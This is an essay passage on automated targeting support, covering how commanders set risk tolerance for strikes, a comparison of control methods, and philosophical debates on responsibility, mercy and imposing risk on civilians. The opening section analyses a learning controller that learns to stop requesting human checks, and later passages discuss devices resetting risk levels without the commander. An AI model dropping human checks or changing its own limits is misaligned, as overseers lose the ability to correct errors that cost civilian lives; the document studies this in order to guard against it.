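If the software has misidentified 200 of 1,000 half-hidden vehicles, careful analysts who catch 180 of the errors have a correction rate of 18 percent. Each check then earns 0.8 points on average, so the controller keeps requesting checks. Analysts who approve nearly everything might catch only 40 errors, a correction rate of 4 percent. Each check then loses 0.6 points on average, so the controller learns to stop requesting checks, and all 200 errors go on to the officer who authorises strikes.

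Because inattentive analysts found no mistakes, the controller has learned a rule that skips their checks, as if the software made none. The rule is unlikely to be corrected later, because without checks there are no corrections for the controller to learn from.

Analysts who distrust the software cause the opposite problem. If 20 of 1,000 identifications are wrong, and analysts reject 18 of those and 15 percent of the correct ones, the correction rate is about 16.5 percent. The controller would learn to send nearly everything for checking, even when the delay would endanger troops under fire. In the study of Israeli personnel on Schneier on Security, explanations reduced such distrust, so a new screen layout could change what the controller learned without making the software more accurate.

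A better reward would depend on what the targets really were. A separate team could investigate a random sample, including targets that had not gone through the check, and the controller would lose many points for each error it let through. The commander could also require a minimum share of random checks and forbid the controller from changing its rules during a mission.

### Which method suits which judgement?

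In the table, speed means how quickly a commander can set or change the instruction, and predictability means how well she can foresee what the machine will do. The ratings are judgements, since no experiment has compared these methods.

| Method | Detail | Speed | Predictability | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk knob | Very low | Seconds | Good if she can see the cut-offs | Easy if the system records the setting and rules |
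| Fixed bounds | Low | Minutes | High for area, time and number, lower for target type | Easy |
| Advance control directive | High | Hours or days | Good in situations it covers | Easy to read, harder to show which scenario the machine recognised |
| Orders with a back-brief | High | Minutes | Uncertain when limits conflict | Possible if the system keeps the orders, messages and reasons |
| Imitating a person | High, but mostly unwritten | Slow to build, quick to switch on | Uncertain outside tested cases | Hard |
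| Stated weight for each error | Low but exact | Seconds | Depends on the model, better with an external threshold | Easy to read, but needs tests to show what the model did |
| Learned requests for checks | High, but hidden | Slow to train | Low if it keeps learning | Hard unless staff save every version |

A commander can combine these methods. Limits on area, time and number are the best outer layer, because they still hold when a classifier is wrong or a language model misreads an order. Within those limits, the commander can use orders to explain the mission's purpose and a directive to settle the few difficult cases that staff have had time to discuss. Learned methods are better suited to suggesting where to add checks than to removing them.

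Whatever combination of methods a system uses, investigators will need to know which instructions were in force. Annett and Giordano propose a continuous archive of the system's decisions and its operators' inputs. For a controller that learns, the archive would also have to include the version used in each strike, because a later version might handle the same target differently.

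## Is it right to let a device adjust the level of risk?

A device can take over more or less of a commander's judgement about risk. At the least, it applies a level of risk she has chosen, as when software sends every vehicle that scores below 0.90 to an analyst. It can also sort targets by how much checking her level requires for each one, as the controller designed by Lowrance and colleagues would. Or it can reset the level, for example by raising it when radio traffic suggests that enemy tanks have broken through. A milder option is for the device to propose a new level and wait for her to accept it.

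In this design, the device only sorts, since only the commander turns the knob. A later controller that learned its own rules would make it less clear who sets the level of risk, because the same knob position could mean something different a month later.

Philosophers have mostly written about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Their arguments are also relevant to devices that only adjust supervision, but the strength of those arguments depends on whether the device applies, sorts or resets.

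### What delegation could improve

Fear, anger, exhaustion and the wish for revenge do not affect software's output, according to the US Army War College paper. This is a good reason to let a device apply a risk level. If our commander chooses a cautious setting in the morning, it is still in force at midnight, when a mortar has killed two of her soldiers and her staff are furious. Sorting has the same advantage, but resetting has much less of it, because the device would depend on reports from people, and fear can distort those reports. A frightened platoon might report forty tanks instead of ten.

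Speed is the best argument for letting a device reset the level of risk. Suppose the commander has set a cautious level for the city, and enemy armour breaks through behind her troops while she is out of contact for eight minutes. Targets still have to wait for analysts, and soldiers may die because of the delay. A device could change the level in a second, but a deputy with the authority to change it could do so in ten. Automatic resetting therefore helps mainly when no authorised person is available.

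Supporters of speed sometimes add that a faster victory saves civilians in the long run. The US Army War College paper rejects this as too speculative to justify a system that endangers more civilians now. It compares the claim with the arguments for bombing cities in the Second World War, bombing that often did little to weaken the enemy's resolve.

An explicit risk level also gives investigators a record to examine. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. Just Security reports that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. If each strike file had recorded how certain the staff had to be, investigators could have seen whether commanders had accepted that rate or had never known about it.

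In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) turned 565 concerns about autonomous systems into questions for buyers and commanders. They want people to be able to adjust a system's autonomy as their risk tolerance changes. They also want a human who is legally accountable at every moment, and logs of the system's inputs and outputs. If a device can reset the level, the log would also have to show what triggered each change.

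The most ambitious claim for the knob is that it makes commanders answerable. Software can cause an unlawful death even when it works as designed and everyone using it means well, so nobody's intention explains the death. The US Army War College monograph *Trusting AI* proposes to close this gap in responsibility by holding commanders accountable "for the accuracy of their risk assessments". The Nuremberg trials after the Second World War set a precedent when judges held that a commander could not normally plead ignorance of reports sent to his own headquarters. The monograph warns that if nobody answers for the software's mistakes, people will use it more and blame it when things go wrong, but if commanders answer for every harm, they may refuse to use systems that would save lives.

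Later events can show whether the beliefs behind a risk tolerance, such as "about 200 civilians remain in these blocks", were accurate, but they cannot prove a setting of 33 wrong, because it is not a prediction. A commander who writes those beliefs down when she chooses a level can fairly answer for them. If the device sorts, she can answer for the result only if she also knew how the device would apply her setting under its rule table, which a programmer may have filled in. If the device resets the level, she has made no assessment to judge unless she approved the resetting rule beforehand.

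### Who is responsible for what the device does?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers built a system that learns from experience, and they may have warned the buyer that it could choose wrongly. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. If it could suffer as people do, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a moral person at risk.

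Sparrow argues that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He considers this the least that an army owes its enemies, and believes grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control but too immature to be held responsible themselves.

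The argument hardly applies to a device that uses a fixed level. Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, like artillery whose shells sometimes land off target. Sorting is closer to another of his cases, a fighter pilot who sees only icons that software has labelled friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong. An officer who first sees a target at the final authorisation, with a strike already prepared, is in much the same position. When the device resets the level, the commander is in a worse position too, because she did not choose the level under which the mistake happened.

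Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the best reply. They deny that the use of child soldiers creates a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, knew what would follow and is responsible for it. Handing a deadly task to something that is not competent to do it is negligent, however independent it is.

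Simpson and Müller then compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. Society decides how reliable the bridge has to be, given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed. They call this the tolerance level. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood washes the bridge away, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to build for such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Some deaths from a well-regulated weapon would likewise be nobody's fault, and Simpson and Müller do not think this makes the weapon wrong to use.

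This argument is persuasive for risks that someone has measured. Engineers know from long records how often rivers flood, but an army that takes a classifier into a new city has no such records. An error that looks like a freak event may be a common one that nobody tested for. An army should be able to blame bad luck only if it had already measured how often such errors occur.

The reply is also weaker when a device resets the risk level. Simpson and Müller suggest that engineers and operators lose responsibility when a system can choose its own ends, and they defend only systems whose ends people have fixed. A risk level sets how much danger to bystanders a mission is worth. A device that follows a written rule for changing the level still carries out someone's choice, but one that has learned for itself when to change it comes much closer to choosing its own ends.

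Some philosophers have suggested that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute and Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described this as a "moral gambit". The person hopes that the system will behave as predicted, knows that it may not, and accepts moral responsibility either way. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit is justified only for non-lethal autonomous weapons.

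Acceptance partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness to the commander, because she has volunteered. It gives the relatives the name of someone responsible, but doesn't explain why the person died. It also means little without consequences, such as an inquiry that can end her career. And she can only accept a gamble if she roughly knows its size. She can know this for a device that applies a given level in tested conditions, but not for one that may pick any level between 0 and 100, though a limit such as "never above 40" would help.

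### Judgement, respect and mercy

Another objection is that only a moral agent should weigh lives. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can turn moral reasoning into rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises their view and replies that it presupposes an incoherent idea of autonomous weapons. In other words, if a machine makes no real decisions, it cannot make them for the wrong reasons, and we should judge the decisions of the people who built and used it.

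That works for applying and for sorting by written rules, because people made the judgments when they chose the level and filled in the table. It works less well for resetting. Suppose enemy tanks are about to overrun a platoon at a bridge that the brigade planned to abandon within the hour. Every signal the device can read points to an emergency, so it loosens the checks. A commander might instead order the platoon to leave. A list of triggers is unlikely to cover every such case, and a device that can only adjust the level of risk will do so even when a commander would choose another option.

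Sparrow later argued that killing enemy soldiers with autonomous weapons also fails to respect them. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that widely accepted weapons are no different. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about artillery, which kills many people from far away but which few now consider disrespectful. They expect people to get used to robots in the same way. They may be right, but people could stop objecting to robots even if killing with them were disrespectful.

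The loss of mercy is a more practical worry. The law permits many strikes that a decent person might still refuse. The two F-16 pilots over Afghanistan in 2010 held back although their rules allowed them to bomb. Suppose each person who sees a lawful but needless strike has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting. If four people see it, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If sorting removes three of those people, the chance falls to 10 percent.

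Defenders of automation can reply that people who can show mercy can also take revenge, and that software can do neither. This reply is strong when a machine acting alone would replace the soldier. It is weaker when software only does the sorting, because that removes people from the middle of the process but leaves an officer at the end. The officer may be as angry as anyone, and fewer colleagues will have had a chance to object before the target reaches him.

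### Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

The people who live in the city have not agreed to any level of risk. Lack of consent alone does not make a risk wrong, because almost everything people do puts others in some danger, and a ban on all such risks would rule out driving. Philosophers therefore ask what can justify a risk to people who did not consent to it.

Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only 11 people die, but that million now face five times their original risk for the benefit of everyone else. Lenman concludes that whoever imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each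 person affected, not just reduce the total.

A commander who raises her risk tolerance to protect her soldiers follows something like the second policy, since she makes them safer by putting residents at greater risk. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon can still be fair to residents on two conditions. It must put them at less risk than an all-human force would, and its makers must have reduced that risk as far as technology allows. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a dam that might burst but still leaves the villagers below it safer than they were with the floods. The soldiers gain more than the residents do, but neither group is worse off.

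A device can lower the average risk to civilians and still leave some of them worse off. For example, it might halve the danger to most residents but put ambulance crews in more danger because it often mistakes ambulances for army trucks. The US Army War College authors consider this unfair even if total harm falls. They advise commanders to correct such biases or, if they can't, to allow for them when setting the risk tolerance.

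The number of strikes matters as well. Suppose an all-human process makes 100 strikes a week and kills 0.10 civilians per strike, or ten in total. If a sorting device halves the deaths per strike but allows 400 strikes a week, the weekly total doubles to 20. The comparison with an all-human force should therefore cover the whole campaign. A careless all-human force would also be easy to improve on, which is why the second condition is needed.

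### How sure must she be?

Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that the chance of killing an innocent person affects how badly the killer wrongs the victim. In his example, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, workers have checked the building, and there is a 1 percent chance that anyone is inside. In another, Allie hears a voice that might be a television, but there is an 80 percent chance that it is a person. Most people would blame Allie more in the second case, but Lazar thinks the killing itself is also a graver wrong, even though Bruce dies in both.

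One reason is disrespect. If Allie goes ahead at 80 percent, she values avoiding an innocent death at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At 1 percent, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit. The other is security, because someone who will act at 80 percent makes Bruce's survival depend much more on luck. When the victim is the intended target, Lazar thinks the wrong grows at an increasing rate as innocence becomes more likely. Lazar (2015) uses the same idea to explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers.

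A risk setting makes explicit what Allie reveals by her action. The commander commits in advance to striking whenever the danger to innocent people is within the set level. If Lazar is right, a commander who kills people by mistake under a permissive setting wrongs them more gravely than one who does so under a strict setting, even when the deaths look the same.

For Lazar, the probability that matters is the one the killer sincerely believes. A commander may sincerely think that a score of 0.95 means 95 percent when it means 28 percent in her city. By Lazar's measure, her mistake reduces the wrong to the victim, though one can still blame her for not asking. If a device raises the level of risk while she is busy elsewhere, there may be no one who holds any belief about the danger to the victim, and then Lazar's measure cannot be applied. That seems to be a reason against such a device.

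In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) rejects the view that a balance of military and humanitarian considerations alone determines how certain soldiers must be and how much danger they must accept. Haque argues that this balancing ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and that it would sometimes permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably civilians. Haque therefore adds duties of precaution to the minimum of reasonable belief. Soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and then take further precautions unless these would increase the danger to themselves substantially more than they reduced the danger to civilians. Soldiers who cannot or will not do this must hold their fire.

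*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) keeps a minimum threshold but sets it at "more likely than not". It argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die, and that this difference also matters little when soldiers have special duties to protect one another. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed threshold and considers fitting moral rules into decision theory instead.

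A minimum has a practical advantage in any device that adjusts risk, because engineers can build it in as a stop that neither the knob nor an automatic change can override. This limits the damage if an officer misreads the situation or the device makes a wrong adjustment.

### Must soldiers accept danger to spare civilians?

In 2005 the Israelis Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a general, argued that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians on the other side who are not under its control. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform and that a conscript, like a civilian, did not choose the danger. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care around the enemy's civilians as they would around their own. They argued that soldiers carry weapons and threaten others, and that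 a civilian's claim not to be killed does not depend on her nationality. Simpson and Müller side with Margalit and Walzer.

A single case shows how far apart these positions are. Our commander's infantry in the city is under mortar fire. The software finds three men on a roof with a long tube. She judges the chance that they are the mortar crew to be 0.70; otherwise, they are residents mending a water pipe. If they are the crew and she leaves them alone, ten of her soldiers will die. She can send a squad to a nearby roof to find out who they are, but on average one soldier would die as a result.

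Firing at once would kill 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 civilians on average. If she counts a civilian's death as w times as bad as a soldier's, she should fire without a look when (1 − p) × 3 × w is less than 1, or p is greater than 1 − 1/(3w). None of these writers gives a value for w, so the values in the table are illustrative. The value for Haque is based on reading "substantially more" danger as twice as much. The value for Margalit and Walzer is based on a hypothetical army that would accept three soldiers' deaths to avoid killing one of its own civilians.

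| Position | Value of w | Fire without a look above | At 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin | 0.5 | 0.33, or the legal minimum if that is higher | Fire |
| Equal weight | 1 | 0.67 | Fire |
| Haque | 2 | 0.83 | Look first |
| Margalit and Walzer | 3 | 0.89 | Look first |

*Deontological Distinction in War* would probably set the level near or below equal weight, but not below one half. Simpson and Müller's test depends on what officers do without the device. If officers fire only above 0.80, the device's level must be at least as strict, and stricter if the technology allows it. By Lazar's reasoning, a commander who fires at 0.70 to protect her squad shows that she values each civilian's life at no more than about 1.1 soldiers' lives.

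The software, the roof and the mortar are the same in every row, so the level varies from 0.33 to 0.89 only because the moral view differs. The commander could not determine which row to use by improving the classifier.

The case also shows that, with a single scale, someone who later reads the log cannot tell why the level dropped. It drops to 0.33 if the commander halves the weight she gives to civilians. It also drops to 0.33 if she still weighs civilians and soldiers equally but sending the squad would mean losing two soldiers instead of one. The first change is a moral choice that many people would condemn, and the second is a response to greater danger.

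A commander who decides without the knob leaves even less of a record, as its supporters can point out, but that is a reason to record more. She could enter separately how she weighs the two kinds of death, how many people a mistake would kill and how dangerous the check is, and let the software do the arithmetic. This takes longer than turning a knob, but she can do most of it before the mission.

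### Who should decide what is acceptable?

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a wider group than the armed forces should decide how much risk from autonomous weapons is tolerable. In their view, experts can estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but a community's appetite for that risk depends on values. They therefore want a forum of military, civilian and humanitarian representatives to settle it by discussion.

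Blanchard and colleagues structure the discussion with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The formula multiplies how seriously a weapon interferes with a principle, such as sparing civilians, by the importance of that principle. It then divides the result by the weapon's benefit to a competing interest, such as national security, multiplied by the importance of that interest. If the interference scores 4, the military benefit scores 2 and both principles are equally important, the ratio is 2, which favours protecting civilians and a low risk tolerance. Blanchard and colleagues don't assign actual values, because there is no agreement on them and any choice could seem arbitrary. People can therefore use the formula to identify where they disagree, but not to resolve the disagreement.

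They also want regulators to weigh the quality of the evidence. If testers estimate the chance of a wrong target at below 20 percent from little data, regulators might treat it like a chance of 20 to 40 percent estimated from good data. The same rule would suit a commander's risk setting, which should be stricter in a city where nobody has tested the software.

The obvious objection is that a forum cannot tell whether the squad has a safe way up to the roof or whether the mortar has just killed someone. The US Army War College paper leaves the acceptable risk to the commander for this sort of reason. Another weakness is that a national forum would include the soldiers' families but nobody from the enemy's city, and it might well choose Kasher and Yadlin's row. An international one could include people who speak for the residents, but Blanchard and colleagues concede that it is hard even to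 define the community whose tolerance should count.

Much of the conflict goes away if the forum and the commander answer different questions. The forum would decide how much a civilian's death should count against a soldier's and how certain anyone must be before firing. These answers don't depend on the particular strike, so people can debate them in peacetime, and a commander under fire is badly placed to settle them. Only she and her staff can judge the chance that the men on the roof are a mortar crew, how many people a mistake would kill, and the danger of sending the squad.

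The same division gives a reasonable limit for the device, which should not change w. Suppose a forum has chosen a w of 2, so that the level for the roof is 0.83. If the camera then shows that a wrong strike would kill twelve people instead of three, the level rises to 0.96, and the device could make that change itself and tell the commander. If reports suggest that two soldiers would die because of the look instead of one, the level falls to 0.67. The device should only propose this change, because the reports may be wrong and a strike cannot be undone. Soldiers can also die while the device waits for the commander's answer, so she should name a deputy who can give it when she is out of reach.
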